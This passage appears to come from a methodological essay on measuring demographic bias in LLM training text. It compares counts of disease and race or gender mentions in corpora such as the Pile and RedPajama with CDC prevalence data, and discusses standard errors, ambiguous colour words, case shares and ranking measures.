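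The asterisk is unexplained, but the reason is almost certainly a small sample. American Indian and Alaska Native adults were 1.1% of the survey population, so the survey included few of them, and only a handful of those would have had kidney disease.

We can also show by subtraction that zero is wrong. The CDC estimates that 5,892,000 adults who reported a single race had kidney disease. Of these, 4,436,000 were White, 889,000 Black and 401,000 Asian. That leaves 166,000 patients in the two remaining groups, American Indian and Alaska Native adults and Pacific Islander adults, who together number 3.45 million. Their combined rate would be 4.8%, twice the national figure of 2.4%. If no American Indian or Alaska Native adults had the disease, 26% of Pacific Islander adults would need to have it, which is implausible. The leftover figure is still too uncertain to enter in a table.

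In the 2017 edition of the CDC's *Summary Health Statistics*, the age-adjusted rate for American Indian and Alaska Native adults was 2.7%, tied with the rate for Hispanic adults as the highest of the five groups.

The false zero makes the text look more accurate than it is. Indigenous people also come last in the Pile's mentions of kidney disease, so the two rankings appear to agree about them. Chen and colleagues compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For kidney disease, the tau between the text and the table is 0.4. It would drop to 0 without the Indigenous group, and to −0.4 if the table ranked that group first. The team also required figures for at least five of six racial and ethnic groups for each disease, but kidney disease has only four because the CDC withheld the Pacific Islander figure too.

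### Recording uncertainty

The figures that the CDC did publish for small groups can also mislead, because a ranking has no room for a margin of error. The survey tables give a standard error with each percentage, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. The true figure usually lies within about two standard errors. The following estimates are for American Indian and Alaska Native adults, with their rank among the five groups in Cross-Care's table:

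| Condition | 2017 (standard error) | Rank | 2018 (standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 16.6% (3.02) | 1st | 23.5% (3.48) | 1st |
| Arthritis | 23.1% (3.83) | 1st | 30.6% (2.80) | 1st |
| Liver disease | 4.1% (1.05) | 1st | 2.5% (0.92) | 2nd |
| Ulcers | 3.3% (0.94) | 5th | 8.3% (2.42) | 1st |
| Kidney disease | 2.7% (0.97) | joint 1st | withheld | – |

The group went from the lowest estimated ulcer rate to the highest in a year, though its health can hardly have changed that much. Its 95% range for 2018 runs from 3.6% to 13.0%, which includes the estimates for all four other groups, so we can't tell from the survey which group has the highest rate. The diabetes result is much firmer, because the group's 2018 range was 16.7% to 30.3% and the next highest group's estimate was 13.2%.

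This matters for Cross-Care as a whole because Indigenous people rank first in 10 of its 15 rows, and the paper presents the contrast with their low rank in the training text as one of its findings. Part of that contrast is solid, as diabetes shows, but it depends on the group with the least certain figures. Chance can also change the order of larger groups. For diabetes, Cross-Care ranks Hispanic people (13.2%) above Black people (13.1%), although each estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

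The usual remedy is to combine several years of data. CDC's *Health of American Indian and Alaska Native Adults, by Urbanization Level* pools five years of the NHIS, from 2014 to 2018. SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health and substance use, averages three years of data in its estimates of mental illness. Pooling gives steadier figures but obscures any change during the period.

Where the data are still too sparse, the cell should stay empty, with a note explaining why. Figures can also be missing for non-statistical reasons. For example, Georgia Tech's *US Health Disparities Browser*, which covers participants in the large US research programme All of Us, does not display counts of 20 or fewer. Anyone who collects figures with software should make sure it doesn't read these gaps as zeros.

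### A table drawn from separate studies

To build their table for GPT-4, Zack and colleagues chose 18 diagnoses, including some with similar prevalence across groups, some with known biological associations, such as sarcoidosis, and some with real or perceived links to geography or poverty, such as tuberculosis. They then searched the medical literature for US prevalence estimates, citing 18 sources.

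This approach covers diseases that a household survey can't. Only COVID-19, diabetes and hypertension appear in both tables, although Cross-Care's arthritis row overlaps with Zack and colleagues' rheumatoid arthritis. Separate studies can differ in their years, their definition of the disease and the people they cover, so a difference between two rows may come from the studies rather than the diseases. Chen and colleagues gave up on most of their list because of this kind of mismatch. Groups within a single row are easier to compare because their figures usually come from the same study. The table also has no column for Indigenous people, who fall under "other".

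Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, downloaded the table from the project's public code repository and used ten of its diseases to test five newer models. They call its figures "prevalence rates", but their test compares the racial mix of 100 invented patients per disease with the mix in the table, which only makes sense if the figures are each group's share of cases. Anyone who treated them as rates and multiplied them by population would count each group's size twice.

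Their statistical test also treats the table as exact. If the figure for sarcoidosis were five points too high, all five models would be compared with the same wrong figure, and the agreement between their results would look like confirmation. Reusing a table makes results easier to compare with earlier ones but does not make its figures more reliable. *The Lancet Digital Health* published a corrected version of Zack and colleagues' article in June 2024, so anyone who reuses its data should check for changes.

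### Checking the figures before using them

The most careful work so far covers only depression. For *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Patrick Keough calculated depression scores from the answers of individual NHANES participants between 2005 and 2018. The scores come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on eight symptoms with totals from 0 to 24. Keough weighted the answers so that the results represent the US adult population. Working from individual answers lets a researcher define the groups instead of accepting those in a published table.

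Before producing new figures, Keough tested the calculation on results other researchers had published. It reproduced one study's means and standard deviations to within 0.02, with one exception, and matched national depression rates exactly (8.1% of adults, 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men). This kind of check can catch mistakes in reading and processing the data, though it can't show that the survey is right. Comparing a few cells of Cross-Care's table with the CDC's original would also have exposed the false zero.

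Keough then checked whether the scores had changed over time, because the reference data ended in 2018 and Keough queried the models in 2025. The average score was 2.98 for the full period, 3.14 for 2017 to early 2020, and 3.97 for 2021 to 2023. Some of that last rise may have come from a change in method. Until 2020, an interviewer read out the questions, but in the latest round participants answered alone on a computer, and people report stigmatised symptoms more readily without an interviewer. Keough kept the longer period as the main reference because the latest round is a single cycle and so noisier. When Keough repeated the comparison with the newer figures, the models' apparent errors shrank, but none disappeared.

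Keough also checked whether the reference groups matched the people described to the models. The low-income patients in those descriptions were enrolled in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Low-income adults had an average score of 4.25 overall, but those on Medicaid averaged 5.52. Using all low-income adults as the reference would have made the models' error for these patients look about 1.3 points larger.

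Keough found no defensible reference figure for transgender women, transgender men or multiracial adults. The study reports the models' output for these groups and leaves the comparison blank.

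## Counting diseases and groups in the text

The other half of the comparison is a table of mentions, laid out like the prevalence table. To fill it in, researchers list the words for each disease and each group, search the text for them, and count how often a group word appears near a disease word. The software matches strings of letters without identifying whom a word refers to, so the result depends on the word lists and on how carefully someone checks the matches.

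### From word lists to a table

Most diseases have more than one name, so researchers start with lists of synonyms. Hansen and colleagues took disease names from MeSH, the headings the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical papers, and the clinicians on the team added others. Chen and colleagues extended the lists with SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for medical records. They adapted their list of terms for demographic groups from HolisticBias, a published collection of words for describing people, and a cultural anthropologist proofread the result.

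Gaps in a list of search terms affect some groups more than others. If the Asian list contains "Asian" but not "Chinese" or "Vietnamese", it misses patients described only by those nationalities, and the Asian share comes out too low. A list can also miss alternative spellings, so *BeanCounter* (2024), which counts demographic terms in business documents, searches for both "African-American" and "African American".

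The next step is to turn the lists into search patterns, known as regular expressions, which can match several forms of a word at once. Hansen and colleagues also stripped out LaTeX, the formatting code in many scientific papers. The software then finds each disease word and searches a fixed stretch of text around it, the text window, for words from the group lists. Take this invented passage:

> A 34-year-old Black woman came to the clinic with a cough. Her white blood cell count was normal, and the doctor said that he suspected sarcoidosis.

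A 100-word window reaches 50 words to each side of "sarcoidosis", so it covers the whole passage. The software finds one Black term, one White term, two female terms and one male term. The only patient is a Black woman, yet half of the race terms are White and a third of the gender terms are male. A 20-word window reaches only ten words to each side, and the only group term in it is "he", which refers to the doctor.

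Hansen and colleagues add up the matches for each disease and define a percentage:

representation % = (group terms found in the windows ÷ number of windows) × 100

The denominator includes windows with no group term, so this percentage shows how often writers mention a group near the disease. The mention share excludes those windows and shows only how often writers mention each group relative to the others.

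A paragraph that names a disease three times produces three overlapping windows, so one use of the word "Black" may be counted three times. Because neither figure counts patients or documents, a long case report about one patient can outweigh several short ones.

Researchers also measure associations with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, compared this approach with counting for occupations in Wikipedia. Vectors for "nurse" and "she" may be similar partly because both words appear near "midwife", which brings in associations that have nothing to do with gender. Direct co-occurrence avoids this problem, and its best-performing version had a rank correlation of 0.67 with women's actual share of 96 US occupations, compared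 with 0.59 for vector similarity.

That result supports counting, but Rekabsaz and colleagues reached it by assuming that the text reflects the real workforce and judging each measure by how well it matched the employment figures. Someone testing whether a text reflects who actually has a disease can't choose a measure by assuming that it does. The better argument for counting is that anyone can look up the passages behind a count.

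### Two sets of choices

| | Hansen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | RedPajama | The Pile, with duplicates removed |
| Diseases | 18 | 89 |
| Racial and ethnic groups | 6 | 6 |
| Gender groups | 2 | 3 |
| Windows | 20, 100, 200 and 500 words, whole document | 50, 100 and 250 tokens |
| Window for the main results | 100 words | 250 tokens |

RedPajama is a public imitation of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA model, with about 1.2 trillion tokens. The Pile is smaller and contains more academic material, including medical papers. Chen and colleagues chose the Pile partly because two families of open models, Pythia and Mamba, were trained on it alone, so a researcher can compare the counts directly with those models.

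A token is usually a word or part of a word, so 250 tokens would be somewhat fewer than 250 words. But Hansen and colleagues call anything between two spaces a token, and Cross-Care's software builds on theirs, so its tokens may also be whole words. Anyone repeating the count should check which definition the code uses.

Chen and colleagues chose their window sizes on the intuition that a related disease and group should appear within a sentence or short paragraph of each other, and that longer distances mostly add coincidences. But the top group for each disease was the same at all three of their window sizes, and Hansen and colleagues' overall results were similar at every width, with some variation for whole documents.

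This shows that the results don't depend on an arbitrary distance. The matches could still be wrong, because "white blood cell" can appear near a disease name in a window of any size.

Chen and colleagues report that each run of the larger count took about 72 hours on a machine with 64 processor cores. This computing load limited what they could do to check the meaning of the words.

### What Hansen and colleagues found

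In the 100-word windows, 43.27% of disease mentions had a gender term nearby and 8.23% had a race term. Some of this difference comes from grammar, since English writers can easily leave out a person's race but can hardly avoid "he" or "she" for long.

The paper's counts and percentages don't quite match. It gives 8,630,598 disease mentions with a gender term and 1,023,803 with a race term. If the first count is 43.27% of all disease mentions, the total is about 19.9 million, but if the second is 8.23%, the total is about 12.4 million. Both percentages should have the same denominator. With 19.9 million, the rate for race terms would be 5.1%. The team may have averaged percentages over the sources, as it did when comparing window sizes, which would give small sources as much weight as large ones. The groups' shares of race mentions don't depend on either total.

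| Group | Share of mentions | Share of US population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.66% | 57.84% | 0.65 |
| Black | 45.70% | 12.05% | 3.8 |
| Hispanic | 7.89% | 18.73% | 0.42 |
| Asian | 5.58% | 5.92% | 0.94 |
| Native American | 2.31% | 0.68% | 3.4 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.86% | 0.19% | 4.5 |
| Female | 43.64% | 50.9% | 0.86 |
| Male | 56.36% | 49.1% | 1.15 |

Hansen and colleagues emphasise the excess of Black terms, which is by far the largest in percentage points. Pacific Islanders are even more over-represented by ratio, but they account for only about 8,800 matches across all 18 diseases.

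The sources differed greatly in how often they mentioned gender. The rate was 64.0% in books and 61.7% in Wikipedia, but 4.5% in arXiv, an archive of papers mostly in physics, mathematics and computing, and 4.15% in GitHub, a site for sharing program code. Programmers who name a disease in code are usually not writing about a patient. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of sources, and adding more code would lower it without changing how anyone writes about illness.

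For individual diseases, the team compared the mentions of the four largest groups with US figures from Zack and colleagues' table. Black terms were over-represented for every disease except hepatitis B. White terms were somewhat under-represented for most diseases, especially prostate cancer, but over-represented for tuberculosis. Hispanic terms were under-represented for nearly all diseases, especially tuberculosis. Asian terms were slightly over-represented for hepatitis B but heavily under-represented for tuberculosis.

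Female terms appeared near HIV/AIDS more often than expected from women's share of patients, and near rheumatoid arthritis less often than expected.

Cross-Care found a different pattern for the two largest groups. In the Pile, White terms had the highest count for 87 of the 89 diseases. Across the 15 diseases with prevalence figures, White terms make up about 49% of the published counts for five groups, and Black terms about 30%. The gender counts, however, are in line with the male excess in RedPajama, as male terms had the highest count for 59 of the 89 diseases.

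Several differences could be responsible. Zack and colleagues deliberately included diseases with a known link to Black patients, such as sarcoidosis, so Hansen and colleagues' total starts from a different mix of illnesses. The Pile's medical papers may routinely mention White participants when describing who took part in a study. The word lists and windows also differ. Even the group that came first differed between the two collections of text, so it would be unwise to describe either result as a property of "the internet" or of training text in general.

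### "Black" and "white" as ordinary words

Two of the most important search terms, "white" and "black", have meanings besides race. Near a disease name, "white" may be part of "white blood cells" or "white patches on the tongue", and "black" may be part of "black stools" or someone's surname. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a later model, drops both words from its ranking of the most common identity terms because of their other uses. *BeanCounter* also removes them, because a reading of examples showed that they mostly meant something else.

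Researchers who study race and disease can't drop ambiguous words like "white" without losing most of what they want to measure. But every false match raises one group's share and lowers all the others. For example, counting "white blood cell" as a mention of White people makes the White share too high and the Black, Asian and Hispanic shares too low.

The error also varies by disease. Doctors often order white cell counts when they suspect an infection, so false White matches are probably more common near infections than near hypertension. Tuberculosis, the disease for which Hansen and colleagues found too many White mentions, has an old nickname, "the white plague", and some of the excess may not refer to White patients.

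Colour words probably don't account for the whole surplus of Black mentions. For the Black share to fall from 45.70% to the population's 12.05%, about 84% of the Black matches would have to be false, even if every match for the other groups was genuine. The required figure would be higher if some White matches were also false. Such a high rate is conceivable in business documents, but it seems unlikely within 50 words of a disease, where many matches will be phrases such as "Black patients" or "African American". Hansen and colleagues mention the ambiguity of colour words as a possible partial cause but did not measure it.

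Disease names have the same problem on a smaller scale. "Lupus" is also a constellation, and abbreviations are worse.

### Pronouns that refer to someone else

Hansen and colleagues give the example "He discovered ovarian cancer", which a count would record as a male mention of a disease that affects women. Text about a disease often mentions people who don't have it, including doctors, researchers and relatives. Historically, most doctors and medical researchers were men, so these mentions probably raise the male share, especially in books and in Wikipedia's biographies.

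The excess of male terms is much easier to explain away than the excess of terms for Black people. If a quarter of the male terms referred to people other than patients and all of the female terms referred to patients, the male share would drop from 56.36% to the population's 49.1%. Some female terms also refer to nurses, mothers and wives, so the actual correction would be smaller. Even so, these figures are not good evidence that writers neglect female patients.

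These errors can also hide a real pattern. Suppose that 90% of the patients described near a disease are women, but 40% of the gender terms there refer to doctors and relatives, split evenly between the sexes. The count would then be 74% women (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%). Random errors make diseases look more alike than they are, so even a text that described the patients perfectly would appear to understate a real difference.

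### Patients whose race nobody mentions

Most disease mentions have no race term nearby. This may matter because the "white default" suggests that writers leave out race more often when they write about white people.

Teaching cases give some idea of how often doctors leave out a patient's race. *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* reviewed 278 cases from a medical school in North Carolina and 983 from one in Minnesota. Race was missing from 76.6% of the North Carolina cases and 96.7% of the Minnesota cases. The Minnesota cases identified patients as White about seven times as often as Black, although the state had about 26 times as many White residents as Black residents. One would expect this difference if writers assume a patient is White unless they say otherwise. But only about four of the Minnesota cases identified a Black patient, and the school may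 also have chosen to include more Black patients than their share of the state's population.

Writers may mention race for different reasons. *Race, Ethnicity, and Immigration Status in a Medical Licensing Educational Resource* looked at where race appears in practice questions for doctors' licensing exams. White race tended to appear only in the question, as an incidental detail about the patient. Asian race was more likely to appear only in the explanation of the answer, often as information about who gets the disease. A count gives both kinds of mention the same weight, although only the second kind connects the group with the illness.

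The table below applies two hypothetical corrections to Hansen and colleagues' shares. The first assumes that 30% of the Black matches and 10% of the White ones don't refer to people. The second assumes that writers mention race half as often for White patients as for everyone else, and so doubles the White count.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 37.7% | 45.7% | 7.9% |
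| False matches removed | 41.1% | 38.8% | 9.6% |
| Unmarked White patients restored | 54.7% | 33.2% | 5.7% |
| Both corrections | 58.2% | 27.5% | 6.8% |
| US population | 57.8% | 12.1% | 18.7% |

The rates are guesses, but they show which findings are sensitive to errors. With either correction, White mentions outnumber Black mentions, and with both, the White share matches the White share of the population. The Black share stays at more than twice its population figure, and the Hispanic share at about half of its own or less. So Hansen and colleagues' broad findings about Black and Hispanic mentions could hold despite fairly large errors, but the apparent shortage of White mentions might not.

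### Groups with few mentions

Chance is the main difficulty with counts for small groups. Cross-Care counts seven Hispanic terms, four Asian and three Indigenous near "perforated ulcer". Asian people therefore rank fourth and Indigenous people fifth, but two more sentences about Indigenous patients would have reversed that order. The Indigenous count for "visual anomalies" is also small, at four.

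If mentions were independent, a count of four would have a standard error of about two, the square root of the count. The true uncertainty is larger because mentions cluster. One article may name a group a dozen times, and other websites may copy the article. Chen and colleagues used the deduplicated Pile, which reduces the number of copies but not the repetition within an article.

A table of mentions should leave cells below a minimum count blank, as a prevalence table does for unreliable estimates. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* includes a word only if it appears at least five times in the comparisons between groups. Applying that rule to each cell of Cross-Care's table would remove the three cells with counts of three or four. A minimum of five is still very lenient, since a count of five has a standard error of about 45%.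 With a minimum of 100, the standard error would be at most 10% before allowing for clusters.

### Checking what the matches mean

Chen and colleagues tried to solve the colour problem with a named entity tagger, which labels words in context, for example as a person or a place. They abandoned it because tagging the entire Pile would have taken too long. But only the windows that contain a match need tagging. Hansen and colleagues, for example, had about a million race matches, a tiny part of RedPajama.

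*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) first searches for 97 keywords in ten categories, including race and nationality. A language model then reads each sentence with a definition, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity", and decides whether the keyword has that meaning. In the paper's example, the model should accept "Asian consumers" and reject "an Asian match fixing gang".

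This would remove "white blood cells" but keep mentions of a White doctor. For a count of diseases, the model would have to judge more narrowly whether the word describes either someone who has the disease or a group that the passage links with it.

A cheaper approach is to check a sample and adjust the total. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, used it to study how models learn medical abbreviations. A document that contains both "CA" and "cancer" may use "CA" for California, so a raw count is too high. For each pair of terms, the team took a sample of up to 500 documents and had GPT-4o decide which of them used the abbreviation in the medical sense. They then scaled the total:

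estimated count = share of the sample with the right meaning × number of documents with both terms

The adjusted counts better predicted which abbreviations a model would understand. Across the models, the correlation between count and accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.66 with raw counts and from 0.56 to 0.72 with adjusted ones. Jia and colleagues did not count demographic groups, but their method could easily be used to do so. If 70% of 500 sampled matches were genuine, the true share would be within about four percentage points of 70%. Checking 500 matches for each combination of 18 diseases and six groups would take at most 54,000 decisions, about one for every twenty race matches in Hansen and colleagues' data. Each disease needs its own sample because the error rate near tuberculosis may be very different from the rate near lupus. For a small group, a researcher could check every match.

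The same paper shows why it isn't enough to count documents where two terms appear together. In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues looked for documents that support disputed medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism. The two terms often appeared on the same web page without any connection, so they kept only documents with the terms within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then sorted these by whether they supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. In Dolma, a training collection, 31% of the documents that took a side on vaccines and autism supported the link. How far two of the models repeated the disputed claims depended more on this percentage than on the number of supporting documents.

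The sentence "sarcoidosis is less common in White people" adds one to the count linking sarcoidosis to White people, even though it states the opposite. A researcher could sort matches into descriptions of individual patients, statements about risk, and everything else, and report a separate count for each.

Jia and colleagues also classified documents by type, using each document's web address and first 5,000 characters. Documents that supported the disputed claims came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from research papers. Document type is more informative than dataset name, because a web collection such as the one in RedPajama can contain all of these types.

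A language model that does the checking may have learned the associations under study. If it tends to associate sarcoidosis with Black patients, it might accept a doubtful "black" more readily near sarcoidosis than near another disease. People should therefore label part of the sample without seeing the model's decisions, then compare its error rates across groups as well as measure its overall rate.

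### Public tools for counting

Researchers can now get a first count without running a large machine for days. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index for searching trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the software can count them by finding the first and the last. Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Chen and colleagues ran their word lists through Infini-gram as a check and published the results alongside their Pile counts.

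The tool can also count how often two terms appear near each other, but these counts are less reliable for common words. Infini-gram's online documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists a default maximum distance of 100 tokens. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the software estimates the count from a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. Suppose that 20 million documents contained "black" and that 2,000 of these also mentioned a rare disease nearby. A sample of 50,000 would include about five of those 2,000. According to the documentation, such a search can even return zero for simple words. Users can raise the limit to 500,000 and can check the field in each result that marks a count as approximate. They can also retrieve the matching documents and check a sample by hand.

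A related tool, infini-gram mini, covers newer text from the monthly Common Crawl collections for January to July 2025. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the tool counts single strings and is case-sensitive, but it cannot search for two terms near each other. A researcher could still count fixed phrases such as "Black patients with sarcoidosis" and "White patients with sarcoidosis". The word "patients" makes it clear that the colour describes people, so there are few false matches, but these phrases capture only a small and probably unrepresentative part of what people write about the disease.

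## Putting mentions and prevalence on the same scale

Mention counts grow with the size of a group but prevalence rates don't, so comparing them directly makes large groups look over-represented in the text and small ones look neglected. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Cross-Care, where they ranked groups by their raw mention counts in the Pile and by their disease rates in the US population, and printed the two rankings together. For diabetes the rankings are almost opposite, mostly because the groups differ so much in size.

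### From rates to case shares

The number of times a group appears near a disease depends on three things:

mentions of a group = size of the group × prevalence × mentions per patient

Multiplying a group's size by the prevalence of a disease in that group gives the number of patients. If writers mentioned patients from every group equally often, the mention counts would be proportional to the number of patients. Counts therefore resemble each group's share of cases more than they resemble prevalence.

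To compare the two tables, a researcher can turn each rate into a case share:

case share = (prevalence × population share) ÷ (sum of the same product over all groups)

The representation ratio is the mention share divided by the case share. It equals the group's mentions per patient divided by the average for all patients, so a ratio of 2 means the group has twice as many mentions per patient as the average.

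### Diabetes, step by step

The table below combines the counts and age-adjusted rates that Chen and colleagues published for diabetes with the population shares that Hansen and colleagues took from the US census. The mention shares, case shares and ratios are calculated from those figures, and neither team reported them.

| Group | Mentions | Rate per 10,000 | Population share | Mention share | Case share | Representation ratio |
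|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 860 | 57.84% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 0.95 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 | 12.05% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 1.70 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 | 18.73% | 9.1% | 25.1% | 0.36 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 | 5.92% | 10.7% | 6.8% | 1.56 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 | 0.68% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.0 |

For White people, the rate multiplied by the population share is 860 × 57.84, or about 49,700. The products for all five groups add up to about 98,600, so White people make up 50.4% of cases even though they have the lowest rate.

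Hispanic people are the group short of mentions, with about a quarter of the cases but 9% of the mentions. Indigenous people receive 4.9% of the mentions, three times their 1.6% share of the cases. Their case share is small despite a rate of 2,350 because they are such a small part of the population. Comparing the rankings alone makes Indigenous people look more neglected, since they are first by rate and last by mentions, while Hispanic people are second by rate and fourth by mentions.

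Kendall's tau, the measure that Chen and colleagues use to compare rankings, shows how much the choice of scale matters. It takes every possible pair of groups and checks whether both rankings put the same group higher:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs. From most to fewest mentions in the text, the order is White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Indigenous. From highest to lowest rate, it is Indigenous, Hispanic, Black, Asian, White. These rankings agree on only one pair, with Black people above Asian people, so tau is (1 − 9) ÷ 10, or −0.8. By case share, the order is White, Hispanic, Black, Asian, Indigenous. This matches the text order except that Hispanic people are above Black and Asian people, so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or +0.6.

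### Checking the case shares

These case shares are approximate because they use age-adjusted rates, which overstate the number of patients in a young group such as Hispanic Americans, and because they apply adult rates to shares of the whole population. The CDC table used for Cross-Care's diabetes row also gives the estimated number of adults with diagnosed diabetes in each group in 2018. The White and Black rows below exclude Hispanic people, but the Asian and Indigenous rows include some people who are also counted in the Hispanic row.

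| Group | Patients | Case share | Mentions per 1,000 patients | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.76 million | 59.4% | 8.8 | 0.81 |
| Black | 3.60 million | 14.5% | 20.3 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 4.30 million | 17.3% | 5.7 | 0.52 |
| Asian | 1.62 million | 6.5% | 17.8 | 1.64 |
| Indigenous | 0.58 million | 2.3% | 22.4 | 2.1 |

The order of the case shares is the same as before, so tau stays at +0.6. The shortage of Hispanic mentions is still large, though smaller than in the first calculation, and mentions of White people now fall further below their share of cases.

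CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report*, which pools survey data from 2019 to 2021, provides a third set of figures. Its crude diabetes rates are 8.5% for White adults, 12.5% for Black adults, 10.3% for Hispanic adults, 9.2% for Asian adults and 16.0% for American Indian and Alaska Native adults. With the census population shares, the ratios are 0.88, 1.63, 0.42, 1.77 and 4.0, in the same order.

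The Indigenous ratio therefore ranges from 2.1 to 4.0, mostly because the calculations define the group differently. American Indian and Alaska Native adults are 1.1% of the 2018 survey population when those of Hispanic origin are included, but the census figure of 0.68% excludes people of Hispanic origin. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because in all three calculations Black, Asian and Indigenous people have a larger share of the mentions than of the cases, and Hispanic people have a much smaller one.

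### Gaps and ratios

Researchers can express the difference between mentions and cases in several ways, and each gives a different impression of the same row:

| Measure | Calculation | Result for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap | mention share − case share | Black: +11.3 points |
| Representation ratio | mention share ÷ case share | Black: 1.70 |
| Relative association | mention share for one disease ÷ mention share for all diseases counted | Black: 0.92 |
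| Kendall's tau | (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs | Whole row: +0.6 |
| Chi-square | sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected | Whole row: about 72,000 |

The percentage-point gap is the easiest measure to read. For diabetes it is −16.0 for Hispanic people, +11.3 for Black people, +3.8 for Asian people, +3.2 for Indigenous people and −2.3 for White people. The gaps always add up to zero, because a surplus of mentions for one group means a shortage for others. The sum of the positive gaps is the share of mentions that would have to move to a different group for the text to match the cases, which is about 18% for diabetes. With the CDC's patient numbers, it is 19%.

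This measure has a precedent in medical research. In *Quantifying Sex Bias in Clinical Studies at Scale With Automated Data Extraction*, Feldman, Ammar and colleagues (2019) used software to extract the number of male and female participants from 43,135 articles. They measured bias as women's share of the participants minus women's share of the people with the disease.

Gaps hide large relative differences for small groups. The Asian and Indigenous gaps are nearly the same size, but mentions exceed prevalence by about half for Asian people and are triple the prevalence for Indigenous people. A text that never mentioned Indigenous people would have a gap of only −1.6 points.

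The ratio has the opposite fault and makes differences for small groups look dramatic. Its highest possible value is 1 divided by the case share, which is about 2 for White people and 62 for Indigenous people. A small error in a small case share also changes the ratio a lot, as the range from 2.1 to 4.0 showed. Half as many mentions as expected gives a ratio of 0.5, which is closer to 1 than the ratio of 2 for twice as many, but a logarithmic scale puts both at equal distances from 1. It makes sense to give the gap and the ratio together, because the gap shows how many mentions are involved and the ratio shows how far a particular group is from its share.

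Either measure can also change with the unit of counting. Feldman and colleagues calculated women's share both by averaging over studies, which counts every study equally, and by pooling all participants, which gives large studies more weight. In articles about cardiovascular disease, the gap for women was −14 points when averaged over studies and −2 points when pooled. For HIV/AIDS, it was −17 and +2 points.

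Mentions raise the same problem. Cross-Care pools them, so long documents count for more, whereas averaging over documents would give each one equal weight. Both methods are reasonable, as pooling is closer to how a model is trained, since it processes every passage, while averaging is closer to how the typical author writes.

### A general excess or a link with one disease

The ratio of 1.70 for Black people could come from an exaggerated link with diabetes specifically, or from Black people being mentioned disproportionately often alongside every disease. Relative association distinguishes these possibilities by comparing a group's share of mentions for one disease with its share across all the diseases counted.

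Cross-Care counts about 1.2 million mentions of the five groups near the 15 diseases with prevalence figures. Terms for Black people make up 29.5% of these mentions, but 27.3% of those near diabetes. The relative association is 27.3 ÷ 29.5, or 0.92, so terms for Black people make up a slightly smaller share of mentions near diabetes than near the other diseases combined.

The corresponding figure for real patients is the group's share of cases divided by its share of the population. Black people are 12.7% of the five groups' combined population and have 16.0% of the diabetes cases, which gives 1.27. Dividing the group's rate by the average rate gives the same number. If mentions followed prevalence, Black people would be more prominent near diabetes than near most diseases, but they are less prominent.

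The excess is therefore a general one. The representation ratio splits into a factor that applies to every disease and a part that is specific to diabetes:

representation ratio = general factor × (relative association in the text ÷ relative association among patients)

The general factor is the group's mention share across all 15 diseases divided by its population share.

| Group | General factor | Relative association in the text | Relative association among patients | Representation ratio |
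|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Black | 2.33 | 0.92 | 1.27 | 1.70 |
| Hispanic | 0.41 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| Indigenous | 6.1 | 1.11 | 2.27 | 3.0 |

Across all the diseases, Black people's share of mentions is 2.33 times their share of the population, and the diabetes part of the calculation reduces that to 1.70. The shortage of Hispanic mentions also appears across the diseases as a whole. Hispanic terms are somewhat more common than usual near diabetes, as they should be given who has the disease.

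The Indigenous row partly supports the original contrast between the two rankings. Indigenous people appear about six times as often as their population share would predict, so "neglected" doesn't describe how often they are mentioned. But their diabetes rate is more than twice the average, while their share of mentions near diabetes is only 11% higher than usual. A reader of this text would get little sign that diabetes is a particular problem for them. The pooled rates for 2019 to 2021 give a lower diabetes rate, 1.7 times the average, but this is still well above the 1.11 ratio for mentions.

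The comparison with population shares isn't quite parallel, because the text figure uses all diseases as its baseline. Dividing Black people's share of diabetes cases by their share of all the cases in the 15 rows is a closer match. That gives 1.17 instead of 1.27, which doesn't change the conclusion. The 1.17 is rough because some of the diseases overlap (coronary artery disease is a cardiovascular disease) and several rows of the prevalence table have errors.

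Relative association mostly cancels counting errors that affect every disease equally. Suppose 30% of all matches for Black people were really about colours or surnames. Removing them would lower the representation ratio for diabetes from 1.70 to 1.30, but the relative association would stay at 0.92. Doubling every White count to allow for patients whose race nobody mentioned would lower the ratio from 1.70 to 1.15, but only raise the relative association to 0.93. Errors don't cancel if they vary by disease, as false matches from "white blood cells" probably do.

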